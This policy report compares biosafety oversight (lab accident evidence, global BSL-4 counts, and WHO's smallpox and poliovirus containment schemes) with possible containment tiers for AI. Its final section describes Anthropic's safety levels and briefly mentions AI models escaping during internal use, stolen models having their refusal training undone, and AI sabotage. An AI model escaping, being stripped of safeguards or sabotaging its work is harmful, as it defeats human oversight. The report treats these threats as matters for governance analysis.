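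A fair test would compare accidents per hour worked in similar laboratories doing similar work, some with certification or inspection and some without. Nobody appears to have published one. Laboratories that volunteer for certification may already be more careful than others, which would exaggerate its benefit. Inspected laboratories may also report more of their accidents, which would make inspection look less effective than it is.

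*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024), the best-known recent survey of infections, has similar problems. It compiled 309 infections from journal articles and news reports and attributed 69.3% of them, about 214, to procedural errors. At first glance, this counts against a system that devotes so much effort to fans and filters.

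The survey acknowledges that it is not a random sample. It depends on what people chose to publish, and a rare virus or a large outbreak is more likely to be written up than one technician's fever. Laboratories may also find it easier to publish accidents with a clear cause. Pike and Sulkin, who relied partly on questionnaires, could link far fewer infections to a known accident.

Almost half of the infections in the survey, 154 of the 309, were with *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning that laboratories normally handle at BSL-2. The survey is therefore not mainly about high containment, and an airtight room would have done little for these people. The 69.3% figure is a reasonable argument for better training in ordinary laboratories, but it is weak evidence of how a BSL-4 laboratory is most likely to fail.

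### The case for checking rare failures

Defenders of building verification can reply that infection counts measure the wrong thing. Staff make small mistakes all the time, and some staff get infected as a result. A failure of the exhaust filters or the wastewater system should be far rarer, but it could expose people outside who have no protective equipment and do not know about it. Doctors might never trace such an infection to the laboratory. If the other barriers hold, nobody falls ill, and a survey of infections would miss the failure.

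Some made-up numbers show how little a count of accidents could reveal. Suppose that an unverified laboratory has a dangerous building failure once in 1,000 years on average, and that verification halves the rate. Researchers follow 100 verified and 100 unverified laboratories for ten years, which gives 1,000 laboratory-years in each group. The expected numbers of failures are:

- Unverified: 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1
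- Verified: 1,000 × 1/2,000 = 0.5

If failures occur independently, the verified group has a 47% chance of having fewer failures than the unverified group, a 35% chance of a tie, often with no failures in either group, and an 18% chance of having more. So the study would probably not show fewer failures in the verified group, even though verification had halved the risk. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 70 failures in all, which would take these 200 laboratories roughly 450 years to produce.

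This is a good reason not to treat the missing evidence as proof that verification is useless. But it is not evidence that verification works, and someone could defend almost any expensive precaution the same way. The stronger argument is that a technician who finds and replaces a leaking filter has removed a known route of escape, whether or not anyone would have been infected.

The same argument is weaker for procedures, because staff may act differently once the inspectors leave, while a filter is likely to work as it did the day before. The high share of procedural errors doesn't mean that inspections can't address them, since inspectors check training records and whether staff follow the rules for protective equipment.

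Regulators could test the mechanical argument without waiting for accidents. If the program published how many of the annual tests at BSL-4 laboratories failed, how serious the faults were and how long they had probably existed, outsiders could see how much danger verification removes. A test that almost never finds a fault may not justify its cost, but if faults are common, laboratories should probably test more often.

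## The worldwide growth of maximum-containment laboratories

Inspections can make each laboratory safer, but the total risk also depends on how many laboratories there are. Nobody knows the exact number, and published counts of BSL-4 laboratories range from 43 to 110.

### Why the counts disagree

King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* has the best-documented count of BSL-4 laboratories, with 51 in operation, 3 under construction and 15 planned. These 69 laboratories are in 27 countries, counting Taiwan as one. The report is part of a mapping project that the college runs with George Mason University.

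Garbuglia and colleagues cite two other totals. WHO reported 43 laboratories. Muluneh and colleagues (2025) identified 110 in 34 countries, as well as 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries. GAO reported in February 2026 that 19 countries and Taiwan had BSL-4 laboratories and that four more countries were planning or building them, but it did not count the laboratories.

| Source | BSL-4 laboratories | Countries | Stage |
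|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | 51 | 20 | Operating |
| King's College London | 69 | 27 | Operating, under construction or planned |
| WHO | 43 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Muluneh and colleagues | 110 | 34 | Unclear |
| GAO | No count | 20 | Operating |

GAO's figure does not independently confirm the King's figure, because GAO took it from the same project's online map. Garbuglia and colleagues do not explain what WHO or Muluneh's team counted as a laboratory, or whether either count included planned laboratories.

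Counting unfinished or unconfirmed laboratories can make a large difference to the total. For the United States in 2007 and 2008, Garbuglia and colleagues found published totals of 12, 11 and 5, a discrepancy they consider worrying. But three of the 12 laboratories were under construction and two were unconfirmed, while four of the 11 were also unfinished. Excluding these reduces both of the higher totals to seven, much closer to the third total of five.

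Counts also depend on whether they cover organisations or laboratories. In 2024 eight American organisations had approval for BSL-4 work, while the King's figures imply about ten operating laboratories in the United States. Both numbers may be right, because one organisation can run several laboratories.

BSL-4 laboratories also have no clear international definition. Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19’s origins, experts say it’s time to tighten up biosecurity* mentions mobile laboratories and those that could move up to BSL-4 in a crisis as borderline cases. The National Academies' *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012) lists another: laboratories, including one at Boston University, that were ready for BSL-4 work but could not start it because of local opposition.

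The King's researchers used WHO's criteria for maximum containment. They gathered earlier lists, searched websites and publications, contacted the laboratories and asked outside experts to review the results. The method is sensible but relies heavily on what laboratories disclose about themselves.

Growth since 2023 probably doesn't explain the total of 110. The King's project listed 59 laboratories in May 2021 and 69 at the start of 2023, an increase of about six a year. At that rate the total would have reached about 81 by early 2025. Muluneh's team may have used a broader definition or counted units on the same site separately.

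Counts of BSL-3 laboratories are even less certain. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from Georgetown University's CSET, searched for them in scientific papers because no comprehensive list existed. According to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, this search found them in 57 countries, compared with Muluneh's 149. The search would miss a hospital laboratory that tests for tuberculosis and never publishes, so the true number of countries is probably well above 57.

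### Why countries build them

Before 1990 the United States had two BSL-4 laboratories, the Army's at Fort Detrick and CDC's in Atlanta. It gained three more by 2000, according to *Oversight Without Obstruction*, an article on the American expansion. By 2007, after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn, another ten had opened, were under construction or were planned.

*Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (Morse, 2025) attributes further growth to outbreaks of diseases including SARS, MERS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. Between the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and early 2023, nine countries announced plans for 12 new BSL-4 laboratories, including four in India, which already had two. Seven of the ten laboratories that the King's project added to its list between 2021 and 2023 are in Asia.

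The Japan Times (2023) compared the total of 69 with 25 about a decade earlier. If all 25 were operating, this comparison overstates the growth, because 18 of the 69 were not. The number in use would have roughly doubled.

Although fear of biological weapons set off much of the growth, the military owns relatively few of these laboratories. Of the 66 whose ownership the King's researchers could establish, 41 were government public health laboratories, 13 were mainly for defence, 10 belonged to universities and 2 were private. These figures do not measure how much biodefence research the laboratories do, because public health laboratories can do it too.

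Foreign governments sometimes help pay for high-containment laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a collaboration between Kazakhstan and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency that began in 2010 and included a laboratory for research on highly dangerous viruses. In 2015 China helped Sierra Leone build its first permanent BSL-3 laboratory in response to the Ebola epidemic. Only about 20 countries have a BSL-4 laboratory, so national prestige is probably also a motive for building one, though governments are unlikely to give it as their reason.

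### What they cost and where they are

*The labs where monsters live* (Baptista, Lew and colleagues, 2020) puts the construction cost of a BSL-4 laboratory in Berlin at up to €20 million. Annual running costs can reach 10% of the construction cost, or up to €2 million for this laboratory.

Much of a laboratory's running cost does not depend on how much research it does. The fans must keep running, and technicians must test the filters and breathing air, even if nobody does an experiment all year. According to VaccineNation, Illich Mombo, who works at a research centre in Franceville, Gabon, told *Nature* that upkeep takes 90% of the laboratory's budget, leaving 10% for experiments.

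A donor that pays only for construction may leave the host country with operating costs it can't afford. A National Academies table of laboratories in poorer countries lists a CDC-funded, prefabricated BSL-2 laboratory in Bangladesh. The laboratory was probably in use even though its ventilation was malfunctioning. At BSL-4, a fault like that could compromise containment.

Of the 62 BSL-4 laboratories with known locations, 46 (about three-quarters) are, or will be, in urban areas. The King's report defines an urban area as one with more than 50,000 people within 2.5 miles of the laboratory. This is about 1,000 people per square kilometre, so a fairly ordinary suburb would qualify.

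A city gives a laboratory access to hospitals, universities and trained staff, but an accidental release there could expose more people at once. A remote site offers some protection if a pathogen escapes through a broken filter or drain, but less if a worker is infected without knowing it and then travels.

### Countries building their first

The King's researchers also scored the 27 countries' laws on biosafety (up to 20 points), biosecurity (18) and dual-use research (10), meaning research that others could misuse to cause harm. Seven of the 27 had a BSL-4 laboratory planned or under construction but none in operation.

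| Country | Biosafety (20) | Biosecurity (18) | Dual-use research (10) | Total (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 |
| Spain | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 |
| Kazakhstan | 16 | 13 | 1 | 30 |
| Brazil | 18 | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| Philippines | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Canada scored 46 and the United States 42. The first four newcomers scored in the same range as several countries that already operate BSL-4 laboratories, such as Italy (26) and Switzerland (24), so it would be unfair to treat all newcomers as poorly regulated. The other three newcomers are among the five lowest scorers, along with Gabon, which already has a laboratory, and India, which plans four more.

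These scores depend heavily on what earns a point. India got only 5 out of 20 for biosafety and Japan got 19, but India did far better than Japan in GAO's comparison. India's score was probably low partly because the King's researchers, unlike GAO, gave no credit for voluntary guidance.

The scores also do not measure what laboratories actually do. There is a little evidence of practice in the Philippines, where a study cited by VaccineNation found that biosafety officers had a weak understanding of biosafety. Laboratories do not seem to be adopting voluntary standards either. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) reports that none of the dozens of laboratories that the mapping project documented had signed up to ISO 35001, the biorisk management standard.

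The King's report also ranks the 27 countries that have or plan BSL-4 laboratories on the general quality of their government, using indicators such as corruption and political freedom. Of the 51 operating laboratories, 39 were in countries that scored at least 50 out of 100, compared with only 8 of the 18 planned or unfinished laboratories. A low score only means that a country ranks below others in this group, many of which are rich democracies. Even so, construction is shifting towards countries where enforcement may be harder.

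### How growth adds up

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each BSL-4 laboratory has a 0.1% chance each year of an escape that infects someone outside. Call this probability *p*. The chance that one laboratory gets through the year without an escape is 1 − *p*. If escapes at different laboratories are independent, the chance of at least one among *N* laboratories is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table uses the King's count of operating laboratories and Muluneh's total for *N*.

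| Laboratories | At least one escape in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 110 | 10.4% | 67% |

To keep the annual risk at 5.0% with 110 laboratories, each would have to be about twice as safe, with *p* at roughly 0.046%. Inspectors could therefore do their job very well without reducing the total risk.

The new laboratories may also be less safe than the old ones. If the 18 that were planned or unfinished in 2023 all opened with the same *p* as the existing 51, the annual risk would be 6.7%. If *p* were 0.5% at the new laboratories, the annual risk would be 13.2%, and most of it would come from them.

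These percentages depend on the invented value of *p*, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Uncertainty about *N* is small by comparison. The formula also treats every laboratory as an equal source of risk, although some hardly operate and others run experiments all year. About half of the laboratories with known floor areas are smaller than 200 square metres. If a new laboratory takes over work from an old one, the total risk may barely change.

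The formula also does not account for how far an infection would spread. An escape near a major airport could do far more damage than one in an isolated town. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, a modelling study, finds that the policies of countries with many travel links or especially risky laboratories have the largest effects on everyone else.

### The case for more laboratories

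BSL-4 laboratories are spread so unevenly that most scientists who want one in their own country would not accept that the world already has enough. In early 2023, Europe had 24 of the 51 in operation. Africa, where Ebola, Marburg and Lassa viruses occur naturally, had two, and South America had none. According to HSToday, the pandemic made the lack of high-security laboratories in some regions especially apparent. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023) reports that Asian countries want to study diseases that threaten them locally.

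The usual argument for building these laboratories is faster diagnosis. A country that has to send samples abroad may wait days for a result while an outbreak spreads. *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity in national network*, a paper on India's BSL-3 laboratories, describes BSL-3 as necessary for testing samples from an outbreak of unknown origin. India has linked 22 BSL-3 laboratories in a network, and two leading institutes have trained them to test samples from people, animals and the environment.

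But this is a better argument for BSL-3 than for BSL-4 because, as Garbuglia and colleagues note, laboratories can inactivate samples before many kinds of test and then work at a lower biosafety level. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, points out that governments relied on BSL-2 laboratories during the COVID-19 pandemic to handle patients' samples and help with diagnosis.

BSL-4 laboratories are harder to replace for research on live viruses and for training people to work with them. Andreas Kurth, a scientist at the Berlin laboratory, went to help with the Ebola outbreak in 2014. A country with no such laboratory will have few people with that experience and may have to wait for another country to send someone.

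The case for building a maximum-containment laboratory seems strongest in a region that has none, provided that someone will pay to maintain it. It is much weaker in a country that already has several. Neighbouring countries could share a laboratory, though the others would have to trust the host to test their samples promptly in an emergency.

### No cap and no complete register

No international body decides how many maximum-containment laboratories the world should have. Biosafety standards guide governments on how to build a laboratory, but they do not limit the number built. Licensing has the same limitation. Canada's regulator will decide whether the new laboratory in Saskatoon meets the requirements, but it does not have to consider how much another laboratory adds to global risk. For smallpox and poliovirus, however, governments have deliberately reduced the number of places that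 hold the virus.

Setting a cap would first require a complete list, and there is no comprehensive international register of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. The closest thing is the annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. One form asks for details of a country's BSL-4 laboratories, or of its BSL-3 laboratories if it has no BSL-4.

The treaty has 185 members, but only 78 to 92 countries a year submitted declarations from 2017 to 2021, and they made 35–40% of those declarations public. Of the 27 countries in the King's report, 25 submit declarations, but 16 keep theirs private. Other governments may be able to read these, but the public can't.

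Countries do not have to declare "BSL-3 enhanced" laboratories as a separate category. The King's researchers found 57 that describe themselves this way, 55 of them in operation. Scientists have used such laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus and to do gain-of-function research on potential pandemic pathogens. A complete list of BSL-4 laboratories would therefore leave out some of the places where an escape could do the most harm.

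## International certification of laboratories that keep smallpox and poliovirus

Governments have agreed that most laboratories should not keep smallpox virus or certain polioviruses. WHO asks holders to destroy their samples or hand them over, except at a few authorised sites that accept outside checks. These arrangements are the closest working examples of what a ban on some kinds of AI might need.

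WHO sends international teams to inspect the two sites that keep smallpox virus. National auditors inspect the 70 sites that keep poliovirus, and a global commission decides whether to endorse the auditors' work.

### From 75 smallpox laboratories to two

*Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter in a history of the smallpox campaign, follows the number of laboratories that held variola virus, which causes smallpox. *Post-Eradication Operations* gives these figures:

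| Date | Laboratories with variola virus |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 |
| December 1979 | 7 |
| End of 1981 | 4 |
| Start of 1984 | 2 |

In 1976, before smallpox was eradicated, WHO began trying to reduce the number of laboratories that kept the virus. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The next year, an outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed one person, which gave other laboratories a strong reason to give up a virus they were not using. WHO's expert commission then recommended that no more than four centres keep the virus.

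The last few holders of smallpox virus had reasons to keep it. Keith Dumbell, a virologist, was studying the virus at Porton Down in England, and Britain sent its stocks to CDC in Atlanta when the work ended in 1982. South Africa was politically isolated and feared that it could not diagnose a suspected case without its own virus. Dumbell supplied copied fragments of the virus's DNA, which could be used for diagnosis but cannot replicate. In December 1983 the health minister destroyed the South African stocks while Dumbell watched. WHO could not force South Africa to do this, and the country seems to have agreed because it no longer needed the virus for diagnosis.

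That left CDC and an institute in Moscow. The Russian repository is now at VECTOR, a state research centre in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk.

The count was accurate only if holders knew what was in their own freezers. Grens reports in *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* that in 2014 a researcher clearing out a storage unit on the NIH campus found several vials of smallpox virus that had sat there for decades. The United States had been one of the two authorised holders for 30 years, but nobody had authorised or inspected this location.

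In 1986 WHO's smallpox committee decided that no remaining research justified keeping live virus at the two repositories, and recommended destroying it once a further group of experts had agreed. Forty years later both repositories still have it. WHO's current position, according to its *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page, is that the virus should be kept for research on smallpox and the related disease mpox. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, endorsed this in 2024 and plans to review it by 2029.

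### Permission for each line of research

An advisory committee that WHO set up in 1999 oversees all research with live variola virus at the two repositories, as well as the distribution of the virus's DNA to other scientists.

A scientific subcommittee considers the proposals. In a summary of the committee's October 2014 meeting, WHO notes that all the live-virus proposals it had approved for 2013–2014 were requests to extend existing work. According to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024), the research must benefit public health, and WHO's member states must have access to any resulting drugs, vaccines or tests.

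In practice the work is fairly narrow. WHO slides describe a programme for 2020 to 2023 that divided tasks between the repositories. CDC was to finish testing blood samples from trials of two newer vaccines, while VECTOR ran trials of a Russian one. Other tasks included testing antiviral compounds against live virus.

Most of the national licences described earlier authorise a laboratory to hold a pathogen and leave the choice of experiments largely to the institution. For smallpox, an international committee also reviews the purpose of each line of research and approves the work. The drawback is that this committee also advises on whether to keep the virus. There will nearly always be another vaccine or drug worth testing, so a committee that judges this by whether useful research remains may never recommend destroying the virus.

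### Inspecting the two repositories

In 2007, the World Health Assembly passed resolution WHA60.1, which tasks WHO with inspecting both repositories every two years to ensure that storage and research "meet the highest requirements of biosafety and biosecurity". WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists the visits. The latest were to VECTOR on 3–8 November 2025 and to CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026.

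The inspectors who visited CDC this year assessed the building, risk assessment, staff competence, emergency preparedness and security. They read documents, toured the facility and talked to staff. WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing that needed immediate correction but identified areas to strengthen and asked for an action plan.

WHO sorts its findings by urgency. In the scale that the two repositories agreed with the inspectors for the 2017 visit to CDC, an "observation" was usually praise, and the other three categories were:

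- **Priority 1:** an improvement is advisable.
- **Priority 2:** the repository must put the problem right in good time.
- **Priority 3:** the repository must act immediately.

The report of that visit, WHO (2018), shows the kinds of things the inspectors look at. An air-hose connector had repeatedly trapped the gloves of people working in suits, and CDC was replacing it. Trainees had signed their training records, but trainers had not always done so, which the team rated Priority 2. The inspectors asked for CDC's protocol for checking that fumigation of its isolation hospital worked, but they did not receive it and left the item open for the next visit.

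The team organised its visit around a European laboratory standard, a forerunner of ISO 35001, but did not assess whether CDC conformed to it. CDC therefore received a list of findings and a general conclusion that it met international levels of biosafety and biosecurity, rather than a certificate.

Two people from VECTOR observed the inspection. They had to leave during the team's private discussions and the presentation of its results, but they could see whether the inspectors treated the Americans as they treated the Russians. Because the only two repositories are in rival countries, allowing observers is an easy way to make the inspections look fair to both.

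WHO usually inspects after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance. Inspectors can then enter rooms that would be hard to reach while staff were handling live virus, but they can't watch anybody work. In 2017 the team partly made up for this by choosing archived video of staff moving material and checking it against the written procedure. UN News' *Safety procedures at Russian smallpox lab satisfy UN health agency* reported an earlier team's conclusion that VECTOR was safe for smallpox work "provided that current protocols are strictly applied". Inspectors can't easily check whether staff follow those protocols when the laboratory is empty.

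WHO has also not always kept to the two-year interval between inspections. Its list shows gaps of about three years between some CDC inspections, and no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic probably explains much of that gap of four years and eight months, but WHO returned to CDC 17 months before it returned to VECTOR.

WHO removes scientific and security details from the reports before publishing them. This is sensible, because security details could help someone steal smallpox virus, but it makes the reports harder to interpret. For example, the 2017 report covers "human factors" in one sentence, which records a discussion and no concerns. Readers can't tell from this how closely the team looked. Publication can also be slow. The 2017 report came out 11 months after the visit.

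### What WHO can compel

WHO has no power to fine a repository, stop its work or take away its virus, and its inspectors enter because the American and Russian governments let them in. In the 2017 report, WHO requested an action plan within 30 days, but it also stated that CDC remained responsible for safe work and that WHO accepted no responsibility.

The findings can be enforced only through national law. In the United States, variola virus is a select agent, so federal regulators can suspend work with it, and they check CDC's inventory every year. In Russia, WHO relies on the authorities being equally willing to act against VECTOR.

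Assembly resolutions like WHA60.1 have political weight but are not treaties. WHO's agreement for outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, is binding, but a recent case shows its limits. In October 2026 a worker at a Russian plague laboratory died. Emanuel (2026), in *Did Russia play by the rules in reporting lab worker's death?*, notes that 197 countries, including Russia, have a duty to report any death that could signal an outbreak. Yet WHO did not have enough information from the Russian authorities for a full risk assessment, according to ABC News' *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died* (2026). WHO could ask for more information but could not send a team to the laboratory without Russia's consent.

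The smallpox inspections have nevertheless continued through political conflict. WHO inspected the Russian repository in Koltsovo in November 2025, in the fourth year of the full-scale war in Ukraine, and the American one in Atlanta in April 2026, 15 months after President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO. A likely reason is that each government wants the other's repository inspected and knows that refusing entry would put this at risk. That incentive would be weaker if only one country had the virus, or if the holders cared little about what the others were doing.

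### Why poliovirus needs more sites

Countries could not at present confine poliovirus to two laboratories, as they have smallpox, because some factories grow it to make vaccine, and countries will need to keep vaccinating after polio is eradicated. Other sites test vaccine, store emergency stocks, diagnose infections or do research.

Wild poliovirus type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Types 2 and 3 were certified eradicated in 2015 and 2019, and wild virus of these types could now return only from a laboratory or factory.

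The rules are in WHO's *Poliovirus Containment Certification Scheme, 2nd edition* (2024), which WHO issued as a draft for consultation. They give most of the work to the country where the virus is:

1. The health ministry, or another national body, designates a facility as "poliovirus-essential" because it does something important that requires the virus.
2. The government also names a national authority for containment. This can't be the country's polio reference laboratory, which might otherwise have to judge itself.
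3. The national authority proposes an audit plan and a team of auditors. A working group of the Global Commission for the Certification of the Eradication of Poliomyelitis reviews both before the audit starts.
4. The auditors compare the facility with WHO's containment standard, and the facility has to find the cause of each failure and correct it.
5. The national authority issues a certificate in consultation with the working group. If the group endorses it, the global commission countersigns.

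Facilities must report accidents and important changes to the national authority, which can suspend or revoke a certificate after consulting the working group.

There are three certificates, and a facility can hold only one at a time:

| Certificate | What the facility has shown |
|---|---|
| Participation | It is a suitable candidate, and intends either to meet the standard or to stop work by an agreed date |
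| Interim | It does not yet meet every requirement, but has identified the gaps and has adequate temporary measures |
| Full | It meets the whole standard |

The interim certificate is mainly for problems that a facility can't fix within 90 days, such as those that need major building work. Without it, the commission would have to either certify a facility that had not met the standard or refuse to certify a vaccine factory while it rebuilt its drains.

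The host country must also show that enough people are vaccinated, and that its sewage treatment is good enough, to limit the spread of any virus that escapes. The American authority looks for vaccination coverage above 90%, including in the counties within 100 kilometres of each laboratory. National licensing rarely considers a laboratory's surroundings this closely. A well-built laboratory could be acceptable in one country but not in another where an escape would do more harm.

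WHO describes the scheme as voluntary. A country can issue its own certificates, but the global commission will not sign them. WHO suggests that a countersigned certificate may help a laboratory keep its foreign collaborators and help a manufacturer sell its vaccine in some countries. A vaccine company therefore has a commercial reason to take part, but a small research group with a few old samples may not.

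### Ten full certificates out of 70

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, publishes each country's progress. The table compares the August count in its *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026) with the count in the January edition.

| | 27 January 2026 | 3 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designated facilities | 70 | 70 |
| At the participation stage, with or without a valid certificate | 51 | 50 |
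| Interim certificate, valid or expired | 15 | 12 |
| Full certificate | 4 | 10 |

The August counts for the three stages add up to 72, although there are only 70 facilities. The extra two are from France and Japan, where GPEI seems to have counted one facility each in both the interim and full columns. If so, the true number at the interim stage is 10. The 50 at the participation stage include some that have never held a certificate and some whose certificate has expired, so "participation" overstates some facilities' status.

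A Belgian facility received the first full certificate in March 2025, and Denmark and South Korea each had one by that November. The ten full certificates in August were spread across nine countries, with two in Belgium. The United States, Russia and China together had 36 of the 70 facilities but no full certificates. Three American facilities had reached the interim stage, but none in Russia or China had.

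The global commission wants every designated facility to have a full certificate by the end of 2026, whether or not wild polio is gone by then, according to GPEI's *Three facilities holding poliovirus achieve full containment certification* (2025). WHO's draft rules are less strict, allowing a facility with a good reason to hold only an interim certificate by then, with an agreed date for the full one.

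Most facilities looked certain to miss the stricter version of the deadline. In August, 40 planned to seek a full certificate. The commission had endorsed about one a month since January and would have needed to endorse eight a month to finish on time.

### Why it takes so long

The best evidence on the delays comes from the United States, which has more designated facilities than any other country. In *Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities* (2025), the American national authority reports that facilities waited an average of 19 months for an interim certificate after applying. A typical audit took only nine auditor-days (for example, three auditors for three days), not counting planning and writing up. Nearly all of the 19 months therefore went on other things, such as preparing for the audit, correcting faults and reviewing the paperwork.

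To meet the physical requirements, four American facilities moved their work with poliovirus types 2 and 3 into laboratories designed to BSL-3 standards, and one built a new containment area. Auditors also kept finding failures in risk assessment, protective clothing, decontamination and the handling of accidents, even at facilities with long experience of BSL-3, though most facilities had expected the physical requirements to be the hard part. In GPEI's *Australia, Belgium, Hungary, Canada, France and Indonesia achieve poliovirus containment certification*, Mária Takács of Hungary's national authority calls meeting the requirements "a major undertaking".

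The standard also changed while facilities were trying to meet it. The third edition had 139 clauses, and the fourth, published in 2022, has 158. GPEI (2024) required auditors to use the fourth edition from January 2024. One American facility had no failures against the old edition and six against the new one. Updating a standard is reasonable, but each revision requires some facilities to correct things that were previously acceptable. No American facility obtained a full certificate under the third edition before the fourth replaced it.

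Certification also requires trained auditors. American auditors took courses on five ISO standards as well as training on poliovirus. International courses ran only every year or two, with few places, and the pandemic interrupted them, so the American authority developed its own courses. It also had to bring in an outsider to lead the audit of the national polio laboratory, because the laboratory and the authority both belong to CDC. Britain borrows its auditors from HSE, which already has inspectors and does not run the laboratory.

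Completing certification would require political will as well as money and trained people. Some countries have written the containment standard into law. The United States relies on agreements with its facilities, and compliance is not compulsory even for the eradicated wild poliovirus types. In August 2026, Romania had a designated facility but had not yet set up a national authority to audit it.

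Governments also disagree with the global commission about how urgent certification is. The commission's deadline does not depend on eradication, but the American authority expects facilities that hold type 1 poliovirus to move through certification as eradication advances. There is a case for the American approach, since a type 1 leak matters less while the virus still circulates elsewhere, and a laboratory may not want to rebuild for a deadline that keeps being postponed. But the laboratories could still be years from ready when type 1 is eradicated.

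### Giving up the virus instead

The scheme has produced ten full certificates, but it has done rather better at its other aim of reducing the number of places with the virus. In the United States, 100 facilities reported at some point that they held material subject to certification, and by 2024 only 25 still held it. The UK government's *UK National Authority for Containment (UK NAC)* page records a fall from ten potential sites in 2016 to one by 2025. UK NAC advised the others to stop working with live poliovirus or to switch to heavily weakened strains.

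The difficulty of certification probably helped reduce the number of laboratories that keep the virus. A laboratory that must either build a new containment suite or destroy its samples in an autoclave will often decide that it can do without them. Two American facilities went through a preliminary assessment, then destroyed or inactivated their material and withdrew. The scheme may therefore succeed even when a facility is never certified, provided that the facility gives up the virus.

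Some of the apparent reduction was less useful. *Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities* found that American facilities often switched to types of poliovirus that the rules did not yet cover, rather than meet the stricter requirements. Some had to rejoin the scheme when it was extended to wild type 1. Rules that cover one dangerous material at a time give laboratories a reason to switch to another that is not yet covered.

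The inventories were unreliable as well. When the American authority checked the strains at 14 facilities that had reported type 1 vaccine virus, it found wild strains at five. The United States has no national register of laboratories, so the authority depends on a survey and can miss facilities that hold the virus but do not answer. It also lost contact with one facility after endorsing its certificate of participation.

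## How an AI system could be assigned to a containment tier

The WHO can ask a laboratory to give up smallpox virus because everyone agrees on what smallpox virus is. Governments that wanted to confine dangerous AI systems to a few sites would first have to decide how dangerous each system was. No official list grades AI systems for containment the way risk groups grade pathogens. The closest equivalents are thresholds that AI companies have written for their own models.

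### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about catastrophic risk. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model.

| Level | What a model at this level could do | Main requirements |
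|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that risks a catastrophe (a chess program, or a language model from 2018) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about biological weapons too unreliably to be useful | Protect the model weights against opportunistic thieves; test for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people | Make theft unlikely by anyone except a government; before release, have experts try to get dangerous help from the model |
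| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. It also promised to pause training whenever a model was about to outgrow the safeguards in place. If a model had unexpectedly passed the next level already, the company would lock down the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them.

The policy distinguished deployment risks, which come from letting people use a model, from containment risks, which come from merely having one. Someone could steal the model, or it might escape during internal use, so a research site would face containment risks even if it never released anything.

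Anthropic's scheme closely resembles biosafety in some details. A model's level could fall if society's defences improved, much as HSE moved three viruses down a hazard group after new advice on vaccines. But Anthropic would not lower a level merely because a competitor's model posed the same danger.

British regulators may agree to place a weakened pathogen in a lower hazard group, but Anthropic did not count a model's training to refuse dangerous requests as a reason for a lower tier. Someone who stole the model could almost certainly undo that training for less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

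Anthropic could test models only at intervals, so it needed a warning before a model crossed a threshold. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the level of real concern. Suppose the warning level is 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. A model that shows no warning signs at 99 units is tested again at 396, where it triggers the warning while still well below 600.

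Calculating a sixfold safety margin requires knowing how close a system is to becoming dangerous. Anthropic removed the margin in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

### What the current policy has kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. By then the levels had lost most of their original function:

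- **October 2024:** "ASL" came to mean only a set of safeguards. Until then it had also meant a class of models.
- **March 2025:** Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before it reached the one below, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".
- **February 2026:** It rewrote the policy and stopped using levels to plan for future models.

The term survives as a label for the safeguards on existing models. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 safeguards to relevant models since May 2025, and undertakes to maintain or improve them. For more capable models, the policy has four separate thresholds:

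1. The system can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
2. It can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
3. People rely on it heavily and give it so much access that, if it turned to sabotage, it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. It can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself. Anthropic's tests for this include whether AI progress has doubled in pace, or will, probably because of automation.

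An examiner could look for the first two by testing the model. The third depends partly on where the model works and what it can access, and the fourth depends partly on how fast a company or industry is progressing. Anthropic has revised its definition of the fourth twice since February and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

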